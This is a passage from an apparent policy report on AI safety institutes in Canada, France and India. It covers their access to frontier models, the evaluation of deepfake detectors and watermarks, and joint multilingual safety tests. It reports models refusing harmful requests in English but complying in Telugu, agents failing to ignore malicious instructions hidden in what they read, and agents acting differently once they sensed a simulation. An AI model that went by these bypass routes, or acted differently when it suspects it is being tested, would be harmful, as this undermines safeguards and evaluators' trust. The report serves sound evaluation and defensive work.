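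Testing can also be useful to organizations that have no power over the developer. In May 2026 Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two large Indian technology companies, were among those checking how vulnerable their software was to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys was looking for ways to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software, which it could do without Anthropic changing or delaying the model.

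### Repeating British tests

If the British institute has already tested whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a second team in Ottawa or Paris may learn little by repeating the test, because the biology is the same in every country. On this view, the Canadian, French and Indian institutes should use British and American results and spend their own money on something else.

This reply is strongest for Canada, which belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Under their renewed partnership, the UK and Canada will share some sensitive reports about AI through the alliance's channels. France and India, which are not members, can read what the British publish, but governments often keep the most useful findings about weapons or cyberattacks secret.

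A repeated test can also catch mistakes, which is one reason the Network holds joint testing exercises. Some frontier tests would not repeat anything, because no British team is likely to check Mythos against, for example, the software of a state government in India. Duplication is a persuasive objection to general tests of dangerous knowledge, but a much weaker one to tests against a country's own banks, power grids and public services.

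### Usefulness and harm in use

Urvashi Aneja gave the best reason for a different priority. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026), Aneja argued that India was measuring the impact of AI by counting sectors, users and languages, which does not show whether the systems work or what harm they do. A system that performs adequately under good institutional supervision can cause serious harm without it. According to Aneja, independent evaluation is the part of the answer in which India has invested least.

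Aneja also argued that India could gain leverage over AI developers through government purchasing. The Indian state is among the country's largest buyers of AI, so it could refuse to buy a system without independent evidence that it performs well in Indian languages and is safe where officials plan to use it. High-stakes systems would need further monitoring after purchase. Because developers want the contracts, India would have some control over foreign models without having to build its own.

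The work would be difficult. Aneja cited a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that only 16 percent used rigorous methods to compare models. About half claimed to measure abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without defining them. These weaknesses are a reason for a public body to do the work properly, even if they could also be a reason to avoid it. A company that sells a chatbot has little incentive to replace a flattering benchmark with a better one.

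Other Indian experts took a similar position after President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact, on 29 September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports that they wanted a framework suited to India's languages, scale and focus on applications instead of a copy of the American pact. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

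One of the main arguments for frontier testing is that an institute should do the work that others neglect. Aneja's argument applies the same principle to Indian clinics and welfare offices. If nobody independent measures how AI performs there, that work has a strong claim to come first. This argument depends on the institute doing the work, and so far the Indian institute has not published any such evaluation.

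### Money, people and computers

Whatever their priorities, the three institutes would struggle to match the British one. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute leads, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. At the exchange rate the Canadian government used when it joined the fund, that is about C$49 million, almost the entire original five-year budget of the Canadian institute. It is also more than twice the 13.5 million euros for Inria's evaluation programme and about fourteen times India's five-year budget for safe and trusted AI. Some of the fund's money comes from companies, philanthropies and other governments, but the comparison also leaves out what the British institute spends on its own tests.

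Staff may be harder to find than money. People who can test a model for cyber risks could earn a great deal at the companies whose models they would test. Even the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers over frontier developers, had only 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. INESIA would have to borrow testers from busy members such as ANSSI, and the Indian institute has named neither a director nor a testing team.

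Computing power is less of an obstacle. A tester who uses a model on its developer's servers needs much less hardware than someone who trains a model or runs a large open one. India has put 44 percent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget into computing, so its institute's partners are more likely to be short of specialists than processors.

Canada has also promised hardware that would suit this work. The Government of Canada (2025) planned a secure computing system, led by the National Research Council and the government's IT agency, for research that could include national security. It also offered up to C$200 million to expand existing public computing in the near term. The National Research Council could in principle use the secure system for the institute's more sensitive tests, but the government did not reserve it for them, and other researchers and companies will want to use it too.

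### Canada's agreements with Cohere

Access to unreleased models is the hardest thing for a small institute to get. Canada's best-known arrangement with a developer, the one with Cohere, is easy to overestimate.

In June 2025 Cohere announced that it would collaborate on AI research with the Canadian institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. On 19 August, Solomon and another minister signed a broader memorandum of understanding with the company to explore using its products in the public service and to help Canada sell AI abroad, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The announcement mentions the institute only as one of the government's measures for responsible AI and does not promise it access to any model.

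BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* noted that the August agreement is not binding. In The Logic's *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools*, a spokesperson for Solomon said the agreement would include discussions about "potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's tools. In context, this sounds more like a customer trying out a product than an institute looking for dangers. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* is worded just as cautiously, stating that cooperation on security "may include" exploring research with the British institute.

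People who want frontier testing also worry more about other companies than about Cohere. Cohere specializes in AI for businesses, so even with complete access to its models, Canada would learn little about what Mythos 5 can do to a power station. The government also has a financial stake in Cohere's success. It is contributing up to C$240 million to a computing project for the company, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*, nearly five times the institute's initial five-year funding. That stake is a good reason to publish the terms on which officials test Cohere's models.

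### Canada's partnership with Britain

The link with Britain is more promising. On 30 July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project. This was about 3 percent of the fund's C$29 million at the time. CIFAR described the contribution as support for Canadian research, and it led to the four alignment projects that CIFAR announced in February 2026. The partnership gave Canadian scientists a place in an international programme on human oversight, but research on how to build controllable systems does not give the institute a team that can test systems built by others.

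Britain and Canada renewed their wider partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and work together on security standards. They will also be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which commits neither side to any joint test. The British government also described the partnership as combining Canada's research strengths with its own testing expertise, which suggests that it expects to keep doing most of the testing.

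This could be a sensible arrangement for Canada, which would learn about frontier risks without paying for a full testing team, while its scientists could concentrate on what they do best. A staff exchange would be especially useful because someone who spent six months testing models in London could bring those skills home. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* similarly provides for exchanges between the two countries' institutes and could include joint work on testing tools. But Canada would still depend on other people's judgements, which is what the advocates of frontier testing wanted to avoid.

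### Who has seen Mythos and Astra

For France, most of the known access is at the European level. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait months for access to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says Anthropic then declined to meet members of parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected organizations, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

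On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and said it also had OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). OpenAI had released Astra a week earlier and had previously given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The AI Act may have helped. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models. The Commission had warned that it would seek access to Mythos if it needed to, but it has not said whether this pressure persuaded Anthropic. The access is also incomplete. ENISA does not have the newer Mythos 5.1, and an insider told Techzine that the British institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, had not received it either.

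It is unclear whether ANSSI or any other member of INESIA has its own access. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised guidance to help public and private organizations in Europe get advanced models, and an EU evaluation capacity that should be working in 2027. INESIA could contribute its methods to both. Since the legal power to demand a model belongs to the AI Office, France has a good reason to work through Brussels on frontier testing.

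The known access looks like this:

| Body or country | Models | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | The original Mythos | Reportedly no Mythos 5.1 |
| ENISA | GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 | No Mythos 5.1 |
| Canadian institute | Research collaboration with Cohere | No published terms for access to models |
| INESIA's members | Unclear | Legal power to demand access belongs to the AI Office |
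| India | The original Mythos, for a few organizations | No general access to Mythos 5 as of July 2026 |

India has had some access, but mostly through organizations other than its safety institute. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, there were still fewer than ten Indian participants, both public and private, according to KNN India. The government was asking Anthropic to admit more, and CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, was a possible recipient of preview access. Mythos 5 then went only to the programme's original participants, Trilegal reported in July.

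CERT-In would be a natural place to start frontier testing in India. It already deals with cyberattacks, while the safety institute would first have to hire people and persuade a foreign company, and perhaps the American government, to trust them with a restricted model.

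## Whether deepfakes belong in a safety institute's work

A small institute needs a company's cooperation to test a restricted model like Mythos 5, but it can collect deepfakes from the internet without permission. Public scientists in Canada, France and India all work on deepfakes. People disagree about whether synthetic content is a measurable danger that needs public science or mainly a matter for platform law and the police.

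### Science or law enforcement

In 2024, NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* described synthetic content as a priority in the American institute's work on the science of AI safety. For the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November, NIST announced commitments from around the world of more than $11 million for research on the subject.

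The argument for public science is that testers can measure the problem by counting the fakes a detector catches and the real files it wrongly flags, then publishing both numbers. A company that sells detectors has an interest in choosing a test on which its product does well, so a bank or court buying a detector needs figures from someone else.

The other view is that the law can deal with deepfakes by making platforms remove them and punishing the people who make them. India already has much of this system. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, describes a duty on social media companies to act promptly against deepfakes, a national website for reporting cybercrime and a telephone helpline. This view is most persuasive for sexual deepfakes, which hurt the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake. A detector would add little for victims, who need someone to take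 the pictures down and find whoever made them.

Detecting deepfakes may also matter less for countering political manipulation than it seems. In its *Rapport d'activité* (2025), which reviews its work in 2024, the French foreign-interference service VIGINUM found that AI made content much cheaper to produce. But campaigns still had to spread that content, and generative AI did not yet offer an effective way to do so. An investigator might therefore learn more from the accounts sharing a video than from the video itself. AI agents may have weakened this finding since 2024, because they can run accounts as well as make pictures.

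Treating deepfakes as a legal problem works less well when nobody can tell whether a recording is real. A judge cannot punish someone for forging evidence without first deciding that it is forged, and a bank may have only seconds to decide whether a caller is really its customer. A safety institute therefore has most to add on fraud and courtroom evidence.

### Detectors, watermarks and signed records

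To build a deepfake detector, engineers train a neural network on labelled real and fake files to give each file a score. The detector flags any file that scores above a threshold they choose. In principle this works on any file, whoever made it, but the network learns whatever separates the real files from the fakes in its training data, which may be a quirk of one image generator. Christian Riess of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg explained in GdR IASIS's *Détection de contenus générés*, the programme of a French research meeting, that it is relatively easy to train a detector for one set of images but hard to make it work on another.

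Speech detectors have a similar weakness. At a 2026 GdR IASIS meeting with the same title, Luca Cuccovillo of the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT argued that the leading detectors react to traces of neural encoding, a step in which a neural network produces the sound, rather than to anything wrong with the voice itself. Phone and internet services will probably make more use of neural networks to compress real speech, which would leave similar traces. Cuccovillo reported that state-of-the-art detectors failed significantly on real speech encoded this way.

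AI models can add a watermark to a file as they create it. An image generator might change many pixels by amounts too small to see, following a secret pattern, while a chatbot might slightly favour some words over others. A program that knows the pattern can check for it later. Google's SynthID works this way. But CNIL, France's data protection authority, notes in *Overview and out perspective for artificial content detection solutions* that watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever designed the model. A fraudster can choose a model that does not add watermarks, or try to remove one by editing the file. Someone could also forge a watermark on a real photograph to make people think it is fake.

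Removing a watermark can leave detectable traces. At the 2026 meeting, Gautier Evennou of Inria described a classifier that looks for them. It caught 92 percent of removals and wrongly flagged only one file in 1,000. The best practical attack both erased the watermark and avoided detection just 10 percent of the time. This result is impressive, but the classifier cannot help with a file that never had a watermark.

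Signed records differ because they can also show that a file is genuine. A camera or editing program records where the file came from and what changes people made to it. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether anyone has altered the file or the record since. The best-known specification for these records is C2PA.

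Provenance records are easy to lose, for instance when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the metadata. A missing record proves little, because most authentic photographs lack one. A valid signature does not guarantee that the original claim was true, and a detailed record could expose a photographer who needs to stay anonymous.

### A worked example with 495 false alarms

Even a fairly good deepfake detector can be wrong most of the time when it flags a file. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are fake, using a detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real files. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 real files.

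| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real files | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 files the detector flags, only 90, or about 15 percent, are fake. Real files outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so a small error rate on real files produces more alarms than a high success rate on fakes. If the platform deleted every flagged file, it would remove more than five genuine files for every deepfake.

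The same detector would be much more useful to a fraud investigator who already had good reason to suspect the files. If half of the 10,000 files were fake, the detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be right. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless buyers know how common fakes are where they will use the detector.

Raising the threshold also helps. A detector that caught only 60 of the original 100 fakes but wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of real files would produce 60 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. It would also miss 40 fakes instead of 10. Engineers can calculate this trade-off, but the choice depends on whether a missed fake or a wrongly deleted file does more harm.

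### Accuracy on deepfakes from real circulation

The detector in the example catches 90 percent of fakes, which is optimistic for material from the internet. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. Much of the material came through TrueMedia.org, a free service that journalists and fact-checkers used to check suspicious files. A team labelled each file as real or fake by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out files it could not classify.

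Chandra and colleagues ran open-source detectors on this material and on the older academic datasets that the detectors' developers had used. They compared the results by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the new material, AUC was lower by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The table lists the best open-source detector of each type on the new material, with the accuracy of the best commercial one.

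| Material | Best open-source detector | AUC on older test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Accuracy of best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 82% |

The commercial detectors were clearly better, but none reached 90 percent, the team's estimate of the least that trained human analysts should achieve. The audio figure may be too high, because when the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if they heard something wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The best image detector was almost always right when it called an image fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes.

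The test was hard because people tended to submit files they could not judge themselves, so the results probably understate how well detectors do on obvious fakes. But courts and newspapers need help with difficult cases, so the test fits their needs better than the older datasets do. The commercial versions date from December 2024, and both detectors and generators have changed since.

After retraining on part of the new material, the best open-source detectors reached 75 percent accuracy on video and 86 percent on audio, close to the commercial detectors. Chandra and colleagues concluded that much of the companies' advantage may come from better training data. A public institute could provide such data without inventing a new kind of detector.

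The most important finding for India is that, even after retraining, audio detectors were about 7 percentage points less accurate on other languages than on English, which made up nearly 79 percent of the dataset. Background music reduced accuracy by about 18 points, and other background noise by about 8. A detector for Indian phone calls would have to handle many languages and a lot of noise. The comparison groups all non-English languages together, so it cannot show how a detector would perform in Tamil or Bhojpuri.

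The evidence on faces is weaker. Chandra and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of skin colour on the accuracy of image detectors, but they suspected that the detectors did too badly overall for differences to show. An Indian institute would still need to test detectors on Indian faces and voices before recommending them to the police. India has people who could prepare such a test, including Mayank Vatsa, the IIT Jodhpur professor who complained about the lack of Indian safety benchmarks. He helped to publish DF-Platter, a dataset of deepfakes with several faces, in 2023.

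### The research agenda from Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia led the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' work on these problems, which produced the *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. The agenda was published on 14 July 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). Its listed supporters are Australia, Canada, France, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The United States is not listed, although its institute had called synthetic content a priority eight months earlier.

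The Network did not rank its four research questions or oblige any member to work on them. It began with the safeguards that stop AI models from producing harmful content, especially sexual images of real people and of children. Companies with large resources do much of the work on these safeguards, so the Network wanted more independent research. It was also concerned about fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular use, because even small and apparently harmless changes can weaken a model's safeguards.

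This part of the agenda partly answers the legal objection. The police can act once a sexual deepfake exists, but researchers may be able to make it harder to create one. Mijung Park's Canadian project on removing problematic training data has this aim.

The agenda's next question is how to evaluate watermarks, origin records and detectors. Few realistic, standardized tests existed for any of them, and researchers disagreed about how well particular methods worked. The Network wanted datasets that resemble what people see online, tests in more languages, and better ways to measure how easily someone can remove or forge a watermark.

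The Network also wanted to know how synthetic content affects public trust and whether labels help. A user may not notice a label, or may wrongly assume that everything without one is real. A dishonest politician could use a detector's mistake to dismiss a genuine recording. The Network considered the evidence especially limited for countries outside the global North.

The last question covers new techniques. Existing text watermarks do not survive translation, for example, so a propagandist could remove one by translating an article. Initial research also suggests that text detectors are more likely to flag essays by people writing English as a second language, so using them to catch cheating could lead to false accusations against such students.

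Much of this agenda suits a safety institute because it concerns testing and neutral standards. It gives institutes less reason to build their own detectors, since the Network found that many already exist but that there is little agreement on how to test them.

### What Canada, India and France have built

Canada has chosen two useful areas to work on, detection in the government's own stream and the courts through a C$700,000 research network. Courts are a good test of whether a detector is practical, because a judge needs to know how often it makes mistakes on recordings like the one in the case, and a lawyer has to be able to challenge its result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada mentions the detection work but does not name a tool or give an accuracy figure.

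India has concentrated more on building tools. Saakshya, the multi-agent detector from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, also looks up relevant information. AI Vishleshak is IIT Mandi's project with the Himachal Pradesh forensic service, and its aims include explaining its decisions, resisting deliberate attempts to fool it, and working on material unlike its training data (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Those are the right aims, given what Chandra and colleagues found. The forensic service could also give the researchers realistic cases and use the finished tool.

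IIT Kharagpur's detector for cloned voices has the hardest task because it has to work in real time. If phone companies compress real voices with neural networks, the detector may mistake those voices for cloned ones, which is the problem Cuccovillo described. That mistake could cut off a genuine customer from their bank.

The Indian government has sometimes overstated its work on deepfakes. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told parliament in July 2026 that the government had approved 13 responsible AI projects for deepfake detection. Only three of them are about deepfakes.

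France's most relevant work comes from INESIA's members, under their own names. PEReN, the state's office for digital regulation, began working on AI-generated images in 2024 to prepare for the Paris summit. Its image-detection code dates from that November, according to the public software catalogue data.code.gouv.fr (2024). PEReN also published code for detecting generated text.

At a GdR IASIS meeting, PEReN's Raphaël Couronné described a code library for comparing detectors of fully AI-generated images. His team tested 13 existing detectors without retraining them, then checked the best ones on datasets closer to real conditions. The team set the detectors' thresholds to keep false alarms low, even if that meant missing more fakes. This is a sensible choice for an office that advises regulators, as the 495 false alarms illustrate. PEReN has since tried detectors on material from YouTube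 and TikTok. Its summaries of both projects don't give the results, though Couronné warned that open-source detectors might not be both accurate and consistent in practice.

The French government also promoted a faster tool at the summit. Its *France 2030* (2025) lists a deepfake detector, then still in development, among the main results of 35 AI challenges. The detector would identify deepfakes in under three seconds, which is useful to a newsroom, but the document doesn't say how accurate it would be.

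| Country | Work | Accuracy in the official or conference descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Government projects on deepfake detection | None |
| Canada | Research network on synthetic content in the courts | None |
| India | Saakshya, AI Vishleshak and the cloned-voice detector | None |
| France | PEReN's comparison of 13 image detectors | None |
| France | PEReN's trial on YouTube and TikTok | None |
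| France | Inria's classifier for watermark removal | 92% caught, with 0.1% false alarms |
| France | VIGINUM's detector for artificial images | None |

Some of these projects are young, and the police may have good reasons to keep details of a forensic tool from forgers. But publishing an error rate would do very little to help a forger beat a detector. Without error rates, outsiders cannot judge whether the public tools are better than those companies already sell, which was the main argument for public science. PEReN's approach is the most promising of the three countries' because other people can use its code to repeat the comparison as new generators appear.

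### India's labelling rules

India has moved faster on law than on tools. It amended its IT Rules, which set the duties of online platforms, to cover what it calls synthetically generated information. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that Prasada summarized the changes for parliament in August 2026. Platforms must ensure that permitted AI-generated content carries a clear label and metadata that can be used to trace its origin. They must remove unlawful content within three hours of being notified, down from 36. For complaints about sensitive matters such as nudity or impersonation, the time limit fell from 24 hours to two.

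Platforms can apply the removal rules without a deepfake detector when the content is plainly unlawful. If a woman reports a sexual image that uses her face, the platform does not need to know which program made it. Impersonation is harder because a politician could report a real but embarrassing recording as a deepfake. The platform would then have two hours to decide, and it may remove the recording to avoid liability for leaving a fake online. India Briefing's *Deepfake Governance in India* (2026) urged companies in May to assess their exposure under the new rules.

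The labelling rule depends on technology, most of which companies control. AI model makers can add watermarks and metadata, and platforms can read them. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), Meta and TikTok had recently introduced detectors of AI content, while Google's SynthID was already available. These companies also have labelling duties under the EU's AI Act, so they would have reasons to build these systems even if India's institute delivered nothing.

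Unlabelled deepfakes are harder to identify. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money will not add a label and may use a model that leaves no watermark, so someone has to recognize the fake from its content, which is prone to error. Platforms can use commercial detectors, but the police, courts and regulators need a way to check the companies' results. The rules can therefore operate without the institute's tools, but public authorities would struggle to enforce them independently.

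The Indian government has presented its own tools as part of the solution. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) lists two detectors, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, alongside SAHYOG, a portal that centralizes removal notices. The detectors and the portal are at very different stages, since identifying deepfakes correctly is harder than delivering notices. The announcements do not report that the police or any platform relies on either detector.

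Watermarking is the clearest gap, because none of the thirteen projects covers it. In March 2026 New India Samachar listed watermarking among projects that officials were still evaluating. The same list included deepfake detection, but the government had announced three deepfake detection projects five months earlier, so the list may have been out of date.

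## Whether tests in local languages find dangers that English tests miss

AI developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but agrees to it in Telugu, language bias and frontier risk are partly the same problem, and an institute can work on both at once. But a small institute still has to choose between them if tests show only that the model writes bad Telugu, which is a present harm rather than a frontier risk.

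Studies of language often mix up three findings. The examples in the table come from the Network's joint testing exercises.

| Finding | Example | Who is most likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer answers | Asked in Telugu about a Japanese family, a model invents a film career | The user |
| Unfair answers | A model condemns denying girls an education in English, but only mildly disagrees in Farsi | The people the answer is about |
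| Weaker refusal | An AI agent refuses in English to pose as a phone company and collect a customer's PIN, but does it in Telugu | Anyone the user wants to harm |

Only weaker refusal makes language a frontier problem, and only if the model is good enough in that language to be of real help.

### From school mathematics to harmful requests

The Network's first exercise tested ability rather than safety. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The American team ran the benchmark with questions in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The test itself may explain some of this gap, because the team gave the model worked examples in English even when the questions were in other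 languages.

The pilot also showed how easily a choice of method can change a score. On the same mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 percent and the United States 96.4. The teams compared their code and found that they had read the model's output differently and set different limits on its length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. Differences in method could also produce a six-point gap between two languages.

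The second exercise dealt with harmful requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of the language then checked these verdicts, and the published rates use the human judgment where the two differed.

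On average, 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of their English scores. They were weakest at resisting tricks, especially outside English. On privacy, they did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

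Canada tested in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and France tested in French. India was not in the Network, so Canadian testers handled Telugu, the only Indian language in the exercise.

| Language | Tested by | Automatic judge disagreed with people | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | Answers failed only in Cantonese about as often as only in English |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not |
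| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | One model gave more than 75% of its answers in English |
| French | France | 8.3% | Both models gave over 90% acceptable answers, leaving aside the tricks |

The Telugu results are hard to interpret because some answers counted as harmless only because they were unreadable or irrelevant. The Canadian team thought the safest reply to most of the prompts would have been a statement that the model did not understand the language, but the models almost never gave one.

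In a more worrying Telugu case, the team asked for tactics for a deepfake advertising campaign that used a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused when asked in English, but when asked in Telugu, one gave a step-by-step procedure and a short section on ethics. It wrote this reply in English, so its poor Telugu did not make the advice less useful.

The exercise covered only two models, and the published results come from a single run in each language. One person judged all the Farsi answers, and one judged all the Telugu answers. Some prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to test once they were translated or applied in a different legal system. For example, a request to copy *The Waste Land* did not test copyright protection in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's work expired in 2016.

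France also contributed a cybersecurity benchmark, which the British institute ran on Mistral Large. Japan and South Korea translated cyber tests to see whether a model's hacking skills depend on the language of the prompt. The cyber tests were the part of the exercise closest to frontier risk, but the Network's announcement does not include the scores by language.

### Agents that try and fail

The third exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email as well as answer questions. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany its meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the institutes compared languages in that part.

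*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two agents, one built on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open one. Each agent attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, using simulated tools. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading, or completed a harmless task safely. Hindi was new to the exercise, and Singapore tested it. The table gives the pass rates for six of the nine languages.

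| Language | Tested by | Larger agent | Smaller agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore | 57% | 24% |
| French | France | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | Canada | 47% | 21% |
| Telugu | Canada | about 33% | about 14% |

The larger agent did best in English, but the smaller one did better in French and slightly better in Hindi. These total scores measure both refusal and ordinary competence, since an agent that did a harmless task badly also failed. The French team found such a total extremely difficult to interpret and recommended looking at each type of task separately.

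The malicious requests, 93 for each agent, show refusal more clearly. The larger agent refused about 49 percent of them in English, 41 percent in Hindi and 22 percent in Telugu. The smaller agent refused 33, 31 and 19 percent. The drop in Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers, is the Network's best evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English.

The agents were also worse at doing harm in Telugu. On the fraud tasks, the larger agent was more willing to help in Telugu than in English, but it began a harmful action and only partly completed it in 36 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in English.

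Canada's testers saw a similar pattern in Farsi, where the smaller agent protected sensitive information 8 points better than in English. They suspected it couldn't follow the malicious instructions, because its tools failed much more often in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If they are right, the poorer answers models now give in Farsi hide a weakness in refusing malicious instructions, and that weakness will matter more with each new model.

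The Canadian team also tried a possible remedy, a small model that screens requests before they reach the agent. It flagged 99 percent of the fraud prompts in Telugu and all of them in Farsi. The team did not report how often it flagged harmless requests, which matters because a filter that flagged every request would score at least as well.

Other limits apply to the whole exercise. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The institutes ran each test once, and mistakes in translating the tools' code caused some failures. Agents occasionally detected they were in a simulation, which may have made them more likely to do harm.

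### How a judge can create a nine-point gap

Suppose a tester gives a model the same 200 harmful prompts in English and in a second language. An automatic judge, a model that grades another model's answers, rates 190 answers as safe in English (95 percent) and 172 in the second language (86 percent). The safeguards seem nine percentage points weaker in the second language.

But suppose 95 percent of the answers are actually safe in both languages, and the judge makes no mistakes in English but mislabels one answer in ten in the second language. Out of 200 answers in the second language, it would call 19 of the 190 safe answers unsafe and one of the 10 unsafe answers safe.

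| Second language | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really safe | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| Really unsafe | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The judge's errors account for the whole gap. A significance test would not expose them, since a nine-point gap is about three times the standard error for samples of this size. Using 2,000 prompts would only make the false result look more certain. The tester needs someone who reads the language to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some verdicts of "safe".

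A lenient judge can also hide a real gap. If only 172 of 200 answers in the second language were safe but the judge also passed 18 of the 28 unsafe ones, it would report 190 safe answers, the same as in English.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that in the second exercise, the automatic results looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers found errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Most often, the automatic judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

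Vij and colleagues report that the judge also made mistakes in the other direction, often missing refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of an answer. Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt no would seem rude, so an automatic count would overstate how often a model complies. The judge also reached different verdicts on the same story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition, depending on whether he had a Western name in English or an Afghan name in Farsi.

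Agents are even harder to judge. In the third exercise, the better of two automated judges disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, so India has more reason than most countries to pay for human checks.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advised evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This advice is right, but the guidance mainly covers what models can do and leaves out tests of refusal, where the Network's own exercises had shown the problem with automatic scoring most clearly.

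### Two studies of Indian languages

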